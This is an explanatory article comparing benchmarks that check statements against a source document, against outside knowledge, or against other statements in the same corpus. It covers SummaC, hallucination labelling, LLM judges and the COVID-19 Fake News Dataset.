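# Checking statements against outside knowledge and against each other: how benchmarks for misinformation and factual inconsistency differ

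## What a statement can be checked against

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge statements, such as a post about a vaccine, a sentence in a machine-written summary or a line in an encyclopedia. Researchers measure progress by comparing a program's answers with human labels on shared collections of statements, called benchmarks. Many benchmarks are described as measuring "factuality" or "consistency", but these words cover several different comparisons, and a program that does well at one may do badly at another.

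Much of this work targets misinformation, which is false or misleading information in circulation. This includes disinformation, which is spread to deceive. Some researchers use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes, but *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both, because the two are hard to tell apart without knowing what the author intended.

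### Three references

A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Most sentences contain several, so researchers often split them into atomic facts, which are short, self-contained claims that each state one piece of information. For example, "Mozart was born in Salzburg in 1756" contains two atomic facts, his place of birth and his year of birth. The reference is whatever a checker compares a claim with.

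The reference can be a document that comes with the claim. If a program has summarised a news article, the check is whether the article supports each sentence of the summary. A summary that the article fully supports has source consistency, which many papers call faithfulness.

A checker can also compare a statement with what people know of the world to judge its factual accuracy. That knowledge may come from a program that searches the web or a library for relevant passages (retrieval), from a person who supplies the facts, or from what training has stored in a language model's weights (parametric knowledge).

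A statement can also be checked against the rest of its corpus, the bounded collection of texts it belongs to. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) call an atomic fact inconsistent if any set of documents in its own corpus refutes it. Under this definition, one refuting passage is enough to show that a fact is inconsistent, but a checker would have to go through the rest of the corpus to confirm that nothing conflicts with it.

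The word "external" is confusing here because it is relative. A news article is external to its summary, so a checker who compares the two is using outside information. But if the reporter got the story wrong, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. A summary can also add a true fact that the article lacks, which makes it "accurate but inconsistent" (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021, *SUMMAC*).

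The choice of reference can change which system looks better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) tested the same language models on whether their answers stick to a supplied document and on whether they answer factual questions correctly from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% with the document and 30.6% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The gap between one model's two scores means little by itself, because the team deliberately kept memory questions that were hard for other models. The reversal in the two models' ranking is more informative, because both took the same tests.

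### Entailment, neutrality and contradiction

Many checking programs rely on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of 570,152 such pairs. They showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions, one for each possible label. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

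- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." If the premise is true, so is this.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The premise leaves this open.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The same dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

Fact-checking datasets often rename the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" as "supports", "not enough information" and "refutes". The workers who wrote sentences for the SNLI dataset could use "what you know about the world" as well as an image caption, so even its labels depend partly on outside knowledge, such as the fact that dogs are animals.

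*Finding contradictions in text* (2008), by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning, treats two statements as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true together. This is looser than the test in strict logic, which requires that no possible situation make both true, and it is closer to ordinary reading. The paper also requires that both statements concern the same event. Slides from Stanford (2008) illustrate this with a text about more than 2,000 deaths in the Johnstown Flood and another about 100 or more deaths in a ferry sinking, which don't conflict because they describe different disasters. Statements about different times can also be compatible, such as a temperature of 37 °C on Monday and 39 °C on Thursday.

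It is often unclear from two sentences alone whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, but are neutral if they refer to different boats. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find contradictions only between sweeping general statements. If they always assume one, they have to label a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court as contradicting "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by tying every pair to a single photographed scene. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that annotators agreed with one another almost as well on a later corpus that covered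 other kinds of text.

The assumption may cause people no trouble, but programs trained on their labels also apply it where it fails. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,143 pairs by hand, each pairing a claim with a sentence retrieved from Wikipedia. Only 66 were contradictions. A model trained on five NLI datasets caught 92% of those, but just 16% of the pairs it marked as contradictions were correct. In one case, a widely used NLI model treated a sentence about prospective rare-earth deposits as refuting the claim that Wales has a region rich in coal. The sample overstates the problem, because the team drew it from pairs that the widely used model had already marked, mostly wrongly, as entailment or contradiction. Still, any system that searches a large collection will retrieve many irrelevant sentences, which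 a checker has to recognise as irrelevant.

### Four statements about a dose

A statement can agree with one of the three references and conflict with another, as an invented example shows. A hospital's files contain four statements about a medicine called Ardolan. The true maximum dose for adults is 40 mg a day, but the leaflet in the box misprints it as 60 mg. The leaflet gives the correct tablet strength and omits the starting dose.

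| Statement in the files | Compared with the leaflet | Compared with outside knowledge | Compared with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The adult maximum is 40 mg a day. | Contradicted | True | Conflicts with B |
| B. The adult maximum is 60 mg a day. | Supported | False | Conflicts with A |
| C. Adults start on 10 mg a day. | Not mentioned | True | No conflict |
| D. Each tablet contains 10 mg. | Supported | True | No conflict |

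Only outside knowledge singles out B. Checking against the leaflet gives the wrong verdict on both A and B. A search for intra-corpus contradictions, meaning statements in one corpus that cannot all be true, finds A and B as a pair. Its attraction is that it shows at least one of them is wrong without any medical knowledge of the right dose. It cannot show which one, and if the true maximum had been 50 mg, both would have been wrong.

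Now suppose that a clerk tidies the files by copying from the leaflet, so that all four statements give the adult maximum, in different words, as 60 mg a day. The statements now agree with each other and with the leaflet, but all four are false. Their agreement does not count as four separate pieces of evidence, because they all repeat the same misprint. A pharmacist will notice the error only if she consults another record and that record is right. In practice, checking a statement against "the world" means checking it against a source that people have reason to trust.

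The two versions of the files together fill every combination of truth and contradiction:

| | Contradicted in the corpus | Uncontradicted in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The adult maximum is 40 mg a day" (original files) | "Each tablet contains 10 mg" (original files) |
| **False** | "The adult maximum is 60 mg a day" (original files) | "The adult maximum is 60 mg a day" (tidied files) |

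The same sentence appears in both lower cells. It was false throughout, and what moved it from one cell to the other was a change in its neighbours. (Philosophers have theories of truth to match both dimensions: correspondence with the world, and coherence with other statements.)

Statement C raises a separate problem. The leaflet neither supports it nor conflicts with it, and a benchmark designer has to decide what such silence means. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formalise the choice for answers written by language models. A "hallucination" is, roughly, made-up or false content in such an answer, and their two criteria define it differently. Write R for the reference, c for a claim in the answer, R ⊨ c for "R supports c" and R ⊨ ¬c for "R contradicts c". Then:

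- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if it contains any c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or any specific factual claim that is untrue.

Both criteria give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer that contradicts the reference. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, which fails only the faithfulness criterion. Both assume that the reference is correct, so statement A would fail both if R were the misprinted leaflet.

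The difference has large effects on scores. Valjakka and colleagues had a human annotator label 900 answers for factual correctness, then asked language models to judge the same answers. With a faithfulness-style instruction, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 answers by one model, Mistral-7B, that the annotator had accepted. With an instruction that separated missing information from contradicted information, it rejected 40 of those 147 and missed 17 real errors. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong rejections fell only from 28 to 24, so capable models can respond quite differently to the same loose instruction. A strict NLI program, which can only check whether the reference entails the answer, did worst, and over 98% of its mistakes were wrong rejections. These rejections count as mistakes only because the annotator was judging correctness. In a summary, which should stay within the source, the user may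 want unsupported additions rejected.

### Why finding a contradiction can take outside knowledge

A search for contradictions often needs knowledge from outside the corpus, as *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) shows. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" conflicts with "Mozart was born in Vienna", but "Mozart visited Salzburg" does not conflict with "Mozart visited Vienna", and he could also have lived in both cities. The grammar is the same in each pair, so telling them apart requires knowing that a person has only one birthplace but can visit or live in any number of cities.

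A relation is functional if it assigns each subject a single value, as "was born in" does. For Ardolan, the adult daily maximum is functional, but tablet strength is not, because a manufacturer can sell both 10 mg and 20 mg tablets. Two texts T and H may therefore be compatible on their own but conflict given background knowledge K, meaning that T and K together imply that H is false. In the Mozart example, K must include that both sentences are about the same man, that "was born in" is functional, and that Salzburg and Vienna are separate places.

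Ritter and colleagues built a program to learn which relations are functional from how the values extracted from 117 million web pages were spread. For Mozart's birthplace, the program extracted Salzburg 66 times, Germany 3 times and Vienna once; for where he lived, it extracted Vienna 20 times, Prague 13 and Salzburg 5. The team then examined 8,844 pairs of statements that appeared to conflict, using relations the program rated as functional. Only 110, or 1.2%, were genuine contradictions. Many of the rest could be reconciled with background facts, such as that Salzburg is in Austria, that renal failure is kidney failure, and that there is more than one John Smith. The exact rate depends on their noisy extraction method, and a quarter of the relations they used were not functional. But in any corpus, a program that compares statements only with one another still needs information about how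 the things they describe are related.

### How benchmarks keep score

Contradictions are usually rare, so accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure. In one of the datasets that Laban and colleagues use, 90.6% of the summaries are consistent with their source. A program that always answers "consistent" is right 90.6% of the time without detecting any inconsistencies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class. The program scores 100% on consistent summaries and 0% on inconsistent ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

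F1 combines precision, the share of a program's alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it catches. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. At its best setting, Ritter and colleagues' program had a precision of 48% and a recall of 29%, for an F1 of about 36%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. Cheng and colleagues report an automated judge with an F1 of 86.3 on answers without contradictions and 70.1 on answers with them, so its macro-F1 is 78.2.

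AUROC applies to programs that give a degree of suspicion instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 50%. The best automatic system Semnani and colleagues tested reached 75.1%, so it ranked an inconsistent fact above a consistent one about three times in four.

A model can have a good AUROC and still raise many false alarms when real cases are scarce. The model that Chen and colleagues trained on five datasets had an AUROC of 91% for contradictions, yet about five in six of its alarms were wrong. Precision also depends strongly on the mix of cases. Ritter and colleagues' program achieved 62% precision and caught 19% of the contradictions on natural web data, but it achieved 92% precision and caught 51% on a set that the team had arranged to be half contradictions.

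## SummaC: summaries checked against the document they summarise

SummaC, short for Summary Consistency, is a benchmark for programs that check a summary against the text it summarises. Laban and colleagues assembled it in 2021 from the six largest datasets of this kind. Other teams had built those datasets with different labels, such as marks out of five or lists of error types, which SummaC converts to "consistent" or "inconsistent". The paper also introduced two checking methods, which share the benchmark's name.

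The six datasets hold 10,829 items between them, most of them machine-written summaries of news stories from CNN, the Daily Mail and the BBC.

| Dataset | Stories from | Items (validation + test) | Share consistent | Annotator agreement | What counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/Daily Mail | 1,281 + 400 | 49.8% | 0.65 | The original label |
| XSumFaith | BBC | 1,250 + 1,250 | 10.2% | 0.80 | No unsupported content of any kind |
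| Polytope | CNN/Daily Mail | 634 + 634 | 6.6% | One annotator | None of five types of accuracy error |
| FactCC | CNN/Daily Mail | 931 + 503 | 85.0% | One annotator | The researchers' own verdict on a sentence |
| SummEval | CNN/Daily Mail | 850 + 850 | 90.6% | 0.70 | Full marks from all three annotators |
| FRANK | Both | 671 + 1,575 | 33.2% | 0.53 | No error, according to most annotators |

The agreement figures are Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Polytope and SummEval draw on the same news outlets, yet 6.6% of the summaries in Polytope are consistent, compared with 90.6% in SummEval. Much of that gap must come from differences in which programs wrote the summaries and what each team counted as an error.

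People find this labelling hard. For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, McCann and colleagues tried to collect FactCC's labels from crowd workers, found the results too unreliable and labelled the sentences themselves. They cite the CoGenSumm team, whose annotators reached an agreement of 0.75 only when each example had 12 labels.

### From pairs of sentences to one score

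Earlier attempts to check summaries with NLI models had worked poorly. Kryściński and colleagues found that a model trained on MultiNLI, a standard NLI corpus, reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, reached 52.1%.

Laban and colleagues attributed the poor results of NLI models to a mismatch in length. The models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, but researchers had been giving them whole articles. In the paper's example, a model that reads an article and its three-sentence summary at once assigns a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the article supports the summary's last sentence.

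Their simpler method, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), needs no training beyond what the NLI model has already had:

1. Split the document into M sentences and the summary into N sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the document sentence as premise and the summary sentence as hypothesis, and record the probability of entailment, E.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of its M values. This is the strongest support that any one document sentence gives it.
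4. Average the N values that remain.

As a formula, the score is (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ, where i runs over the document's sentences and j over the summary's. The same example gives this matrix:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
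| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence it would be 0.985. The team chose a passing cut-off for each dataset using its validation half, so 0.67 can pass in one dataset and fail in another.

The matrix holds only entailment probabilities, so the 0.04 could mean either that the article contradicts the third sentence or that it doesn't address it. The method also assumes that a single document sentence is enough to support each summary sentence, which fails when a summary sentence combines two facts from different parts of a story. Pairing each summary sentence with two neighbouring document sentences raised the best result only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

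The benefit of splitting the texts depends on the NLI model. With a model trained only on MultiNLI, splitting raised SummaC-ZS's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a newer dataset, SummaC-ZS scored 72.1% with or without splitting. So the explanation about length fits the older models best, and better training data removed much of the problem without splitting.

### The convolution variant and its artificial training errors

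The highest value in a column can be a fluke of the NLI model, so the second method, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It counts how many values fall into each of 50 bins of equal width. With only five bins, the first column above would become [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], because two values lie below 0.2, one lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and one lies above 0.8. A convolution layer, a small set of learned weights applied to each column in turn, converts the counts into a score for the sentence. The method then averages the sentence scores as before.

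Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 artificial examples that came with FactCC. To make such examples, Kryściński and colleagues altered sentences from news articles by rule. They translated a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase, which they labelled correct. For incorrect examples, they swapped a name or number for another from the same article, changed a pronoun, or added or removed a "not". One altered sentence changes a \$12.6 million lien on a house to \$3.45 million. A model trained on these examples reached 74.2% on FactCC's hand-labelled test sentences. But all the errors rearrange or negate what an article already contains, so none brings in a fact from elsewhere.

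SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy across the six datasets, and SummaC-ZS averaged 72.1%. The best earlier method, QuestEval, generates questions from both texts and compares the answers. It averaged 69.4%. The SummaC results were strong for 2021, but SummaC-Conv's scores ranged from 89.5% on FactCC to 62.7% on Polytope.

XSumFaith was also difficult. SummaC-Conv scored 66.4% on it, and SummaC-ZS scored only 58.4%, below the 63.3% of a crude program that only looks for names in the summary that are missing from the article. A classifier trained on FactCC's artificial errors scored 57.6%, probably because XSumFaith's summaries contain a lot of added material, a kind of error that FactCC's rules never produce.

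### Accurate but inconsistent

Under SummaC's rule, a summary is inconsistent if it adds information that is not in the document, even if that information is true. This rule has the largest effect on what the benchmark measures. It is based on a distinction from the XSumFaith study.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, took 500 BBC stories, each with five one-sentence summaries. Four were generated by programs, and the fifth was the story's introductory sentence, written by the BBC's journalist. Three trained annotators marked every part of a summary that the story did not support and classified it as an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material in the document, while extrinsic ones add material that is not in it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome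 them* (2023) gives the example of a document that reports an earthquake in 2020. Dating the earthquake to 2015 is an intrinsic hallucination, and adding a flood that the document never mentions is an extrinsic one.

The distinction is close to, but not the same as, the one between statements the document contradicts and statements it doesn't address. One of the BBC stories covered Zac Goldsmith's selection to run for mayor of London, and a program described him as a "former" candidate. Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the program misused words from the story, even though the story neither confirms nor contradicts the description. An intrinsic hallucination can also be true, as when a story mentions Barack Obama and the office of US president without connecting the two, and a journalist writes "President Obama".

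Judging extrinsic hallucinations takes knowledge of the world. The Goldsmith story never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one program's summary both correctly gave it as 2016. The same program called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and no Conservative MP of that name exists. Neither detail is in the story, so a checker that has only the story can't tell that the year is right and the name is invented. The annotators who judged truth could use Wikipedia and Google.

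Laban and colleagues label both kinds "inconsistent", citing the XSumFaith finding that most extrinsic additions were inaccurate. Using a single label also means that nobody has to search for outside evidence, as fact-checkers of open claims must. However, Maynez and colleagues, who created XSumFaith, argued that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary.

### How many of the additions are true

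In their own measurements, between 63% and 72% of each program's summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, and annotators judged few of those summaries true. The share judged true was 3.5% for the weakest of the four programs and 10.3% for the best, BertS2S (6.6% of all its summaries, out of the 64.1% with an extrinsic hallucination). BertS2S was the only one of the four that had learned from large amounts of other text before it learned to summarise, which probably gave it more true facts to add.

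The BBC journalists added even more. Annotators found extrinsic material in 73.1% of their sentences, and unsupported material of either kind in 76.9%. The study presumed these sentences were true without checking them. SummaC's rule would still count the unsupported ones as inconsistent, so a program that wrote like these journalists would fail about three-quarters of the time.

A year later, a different way of counting gave a very different answer. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, examined 800 summaries of BBC stories by a newer program, BART. They labelled each name, date and number separately, 2,838 in all:

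| Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the story or inferable from it | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Extrinsic and true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Extrinsic and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 extrinsic items, 51% were true. In one summary, for example, BART changed the story's "Mr Juncker" to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which is correct and helps the reader. The annotators counted an item as untrue when they found nothing online to settle it, so the real share of true items may be slightly higher.

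The gap between 10% and 51% overstates how much the two studies disagree. Maynez and colleagues asked whether a whole summary was true, so a correct "2016" did not count if the same summary contained the error "Zac Goldwin". Cao and colleagues counted each correct item separately, and looked only at names, dates and numbers. BART was also the better program. Neither figure can be safely applied to other summaries, because both come from programs that learned to summarise from the BBC's introductory sentences, three quarters of which contain additions. Still, SummaC's merger rests on the premise that additions are mostly false, which held for the programs of 2020 but was already doubtful for BART.

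Cao and colleagues also built a program to separate true additions from false ones. For each name, it compares the probability from a language model that sees only the rest of the summary with the probability from a model that also sees the story. It then labels the name according to the 20 most similar cases in the hand-labelled data. Its truth labels were correct 91.0% of the time, against 81.3% for a baseline that checks only whether the word occurs in the story. The program looks nothing up, so any outside knowledge it uses comes from the models' parameters, and a false name that sounds likely can pass.

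### What the labels measure

SummaC and similar datasets measure whether a summary is consistent with its source. Their labels are evidence about truth only if the source is true, and building these datasets did not involve checking whether the news stories were accurate. Anything a true document entails is also true, but a statement it doesn't support may be either true or false.

In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues contrasted fact-checking, which compares a claim with all available knowledge, with their own task, which compares it with a document "without guarantee that the information is true". The field's vocabulary obscures this difference. For instance, *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) tests measures of "factuality", which it defines as how well a summary is grounded in its source document.

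Maynez and colleagues found that an NLI model's entailment scores correlated more strongly with their human labels for faithfulness (0.43) than with those for truth (0.26). They warn that entailment is easy to game, since any document entails its own first sentence. A program that copied the opening line of every story would get a near-perfect consistency score, however poor the summaries or the reporting.

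More recent work sometimes separates faithfulness from factuality by design. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses a sample of 540 model outputs, balanced by factuality, model and language, with each one labelled by hand for faithfulness. Researchers can use such a sample to test whether a checker is judging if the source supports the output or is influenced by whether the content is true.

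The choice of reference also affects how human summaries compare with those written by models. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. When they checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average on one dataset, SciNews, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. That deficit disappeared when the team checked against outside knowledge, and the human summaries then scored higher on average on all four automatic measures, by 0.04 to 0.13. The instructions for the other four datasets forbade outside information, and there the human summaries did not fall below the models' average even when checked against the source alone. Source-only checking therefore penalises human writers mainly when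 their task allows them to add information.

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) use SummaC-Conv to train summarisers. A model writes two similar summaries of one document, and SummaC-Conv and a second measure score both. If both measures give the same summary the higher score, the pair goes into the training data and the model learns to favour that summary. Both measures compare the summary with the document alone, so adding a true statement that isn't in the document tends to count against a summary, while copying a mistake from the document does not.

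Another new measure tries to reward good additions. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give credit for what they call positive hallucination, meaning names, relations or numbers that are missing from the document but appear in a human-written summary. This requires no search for evidence, but it does require a human summary for comparison, and it gives no credit for a true addition that the human writer did not make.

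### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a general language model whether a document supports a summary. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) did this in *Rating Roulette* with SummaC's test sets, running three openly available models three times each with the same instructions.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, single run | Balanced accuracy, majority of three runs | Agreement with itself |
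|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 59.1% | 61.4% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 79.4% | 80.6% | 0.79 |

Only Qwen3 scored above SummaC-Conv's 74.4%, and it did so without a cut-off tuned to each dataset. Much stronger models had appeared by late 2026, so these scores are a lower bound on what such judges can do.

The last column uses Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. Llama 3.1 often gave different verdicts on the same summary from one run to the next. Removing the randomness from the models' output made their verdicts repeatable but slightly lowered accuracy for all three. Taking a majority vote worked better.

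As judges improve, mistakes in the human labels account for more of their apparent errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SummEval and QAGS-C (235 news summaries), two datasets from TRUE, a benchmark much like SummaC. Two of the researchers then rechecked human labels that either model had disagreed with. They reviewed all 41 disputed labels in QAGS-C and overturned 22, almost a tenth of the dataset. Correcting these raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%. Where both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time on QAGS-C and 87% of the time in a sample of 100 disputes from SummEval.

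These reviewers were not independent of the models, because they read each model's explanation before deciding. They also didn't review cases where the models and the label agreed, so any error they shared remains. But SummEval gives another reason for caution about the labels. SummaC and TRUE describe the same rule for it, that a summary counts as consistent only if all three expert annotators gave it full marks, yet 9.4% of the summaries are inconsistent in SummaC's version and 18.4% in TRUE's. SummaC's version has 1,700 summaries and TRUE's has 1,600, far too small a difference to explain the gap.

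### Whether human labels follow the strict rule

A summary should count as consistent only if the document supports every sentence in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people label summaries that way. Most benchmarks record one human verdict for a whole summary, so the team had five open models judge each sentence as supported (1) or unsupported (0). They then took the minimum of each summary's scores, which is 0 if any sentence is unsupported, and the mean, which gives partial credit. If annotators require support for every sentence, their labels should follow the minimum more closely than the mean.

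The labels correlated better with the mean for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five judges on the other two. The correlations below are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries in which all five judges faulted a sentence | Faulted sentences that a person confirmed as unsupported |
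|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. To rule this out, the team calculated the error rate that would produce it and had a person label 492 sentences. Every judge's error rate was below that limit, though the worst judge was wrong on 29% of sentences in one benchmark. The gaps for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are too small to support much of a conclusion on their own.

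The last column is more direct evidence. A reviewer checked 78 sentences that all five judges had faulted in summaries labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The sample is small, and some of the errors in HaluEval are leftover web-page text, which an annotator might reasonably have ignored. Even so, a summary that a human labelled "faithful" can clearly still contain unsupported sentences.

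This affects how researchers rank checking programs. SummaC-ZS averages the sentence scores, so the summary in the example above scored 0.67 despite its one unsupported sentence, while the strict rule would have given it 0.04. A nine-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence would still average about 0.89. Zhang and colleagues point out that if annotators are lenient in the same way, an equally lenient program can top the ranking, and a stricter, better program will look worse.

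Some newer evaluations avoid a single verdict. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) splits each summary into atomic facts and reports the share that the source supports, so a summary with 9 supported facts out of 10 scores 0.9. This score is also an average, but readers can see from it that a tenth of the facts are unsupported. The method still relies on someone judging each fact correctly. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets with human labels for each sentence and found the same leniency there, with unsupported details in sentences that people had labelled faithful.

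## The COVID-19 Fake News Dataset: posts labelled by fact-checkers and official accounts

A SummaC checker receives both the summary and the article that determines its label. In many datasets that researchers built during the pandemic, people label each post as true or false, and a program has to predict the label from the post alone. Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020) released one of these, the COVID-19 Fake News Dataset, in *Fighting an Infodemic*. It contains 10,700 English posts and headlines, 5,600 labelled "real" and 5,100 labelled "fake".

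### Two routes to a label

Most of the fake items came from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, Snopes and India's Boomlive, whose journalists had investigated the claims. Patwa and colleagues also used tools that search published fact-checks, and compared the items with the original documents.

The posts labelled "real" are tweets from 14 official or verified sources, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Indian Council of Medical Research. A person read each tweet and kept it if it contained useful information, such as case numbers, government policies or progress on vaccines. A useful tweet can still be wrong, so the label depends mainly on trusting the account.

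The labels for both classes depend on outside knowledge, held by fact-checkers for one class and by public institutions for the other. The program receives neither the fact-checkers' articles nor the institutions' records.

These rules also keep true posts by ordinary people out of the "real" class, while allowing in a health ministry's tweet that is informative but mistaken. The label therefore reflects both a post's truth and its source, and a program can score well by recognising either.

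Some labels do not fit the text. One item labelled "fake" reads "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19". This is a fact-checker's description of a hoax, and it is true as written. Li, Kollapally and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detection and Behavioral Analysis*, quote another "fake" item from the dataset, a headline about experts rejecting claims that cow dung and yoga prevent COVID-19. Gupta, Sukumaran and colleagues (2021), in *Hostility Detection and Covid-19 Fake News Detection in Social Media*, found a few more wrong labels in cases where their program's prediction differed from the label and was correct.

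### How word frequencies reach 93%

Patwa and colleagues tested four simple classifiers, all of them claim-only, meaning that they judge a statement from its wording with no evidence. The best was a support vector machine (SVM), which works as follows:

1. Remove links, punctuation and very common words such as "the".
2. Turn each post into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. The number is high if the word is frequent in the post and rare in other posts. A common formula is tf × log(N/n), where tf is the word's count in the post, N the number of posts and n the number of posts that contain the word.
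3. Learn a weight for each word from 6,420 labelled posts, choosing the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin.
4. Add up the weighted numbers for a new post, and answer "real" or "fake" depending on which side of a cut-off the sum falls.

The SVM reached an F1 of 93.32% on 2,140 test posts and got about 143 wrong. Logistic regression, a similar method, reached 91.96%, and two methods based on decision trees reached 86.96% and 85.39%. All the experiments together took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

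This procedure gives the program no way to check whether a claim is true. One real tweet announces that India has approved 1,000 testing laboratories. If someone changed the figure to 5,000, almost every word and weight would stay the same, and the verdict very probably would not change. The program would also have difficulty distinguishing the correct 40 mg limit for Ardolan from the misprinted 60 mg.

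People also find the task hard without evidence. For *Mega-COV* (Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and colleagues, 2020), two annotators judged, without outside sources, 150 posts that a classifier had labelled fake. On average they answered "unknown" for 57% of the posts, "fake" for 39% and "true" for 3%. An SVM that gets 93% right from the words alone must be using something other than the evidence a careful reader would need.

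### Cues of source and style

The published statistics below suggest what that is. The first four rows come from Patwa and colleagues, and the last two from Li and colleagues' counts on 8,560 of the posts.

| | Fake | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per post | 21.65 | 31.97 |
| Average characters per post | 143.26 | 218.37 |
| Different words used | 19,728 | 22,916 |
| Words in this class's top ten only | coronavirus, will, trump, says, video, vaccine, virus | cases, tests, number, total, reported, confirmed, states |
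| Hashtags per post | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Mentions of other accounts per post | 0.16 | 0.47 |

Real posts are almost 50% longer than fake ones, and their typical words are those of a daily bulletin on tests and cases. The typical words of fake posts include "says" and "video", and are closer to the language of headlines about viral claims. The two classes share only 5,141 of the 37,503 different words in the dataset, or about 14%. The name used for the disease also helps tell them apart, as Li and colleagues note that "coronavirus" is more common in fake posts and "covid19" in real ones.

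They also trained an SVM on five numbers for each post instead of its words: a sentiment score and the counts of words, characters, hashtags and mentions. It was right 80.02% of the time, while always answering "real" would be right 52% of the time. However, deleting all hashtags and mentions lowered the accuracy of a much stronger program only from 95.61% to 94.81%.

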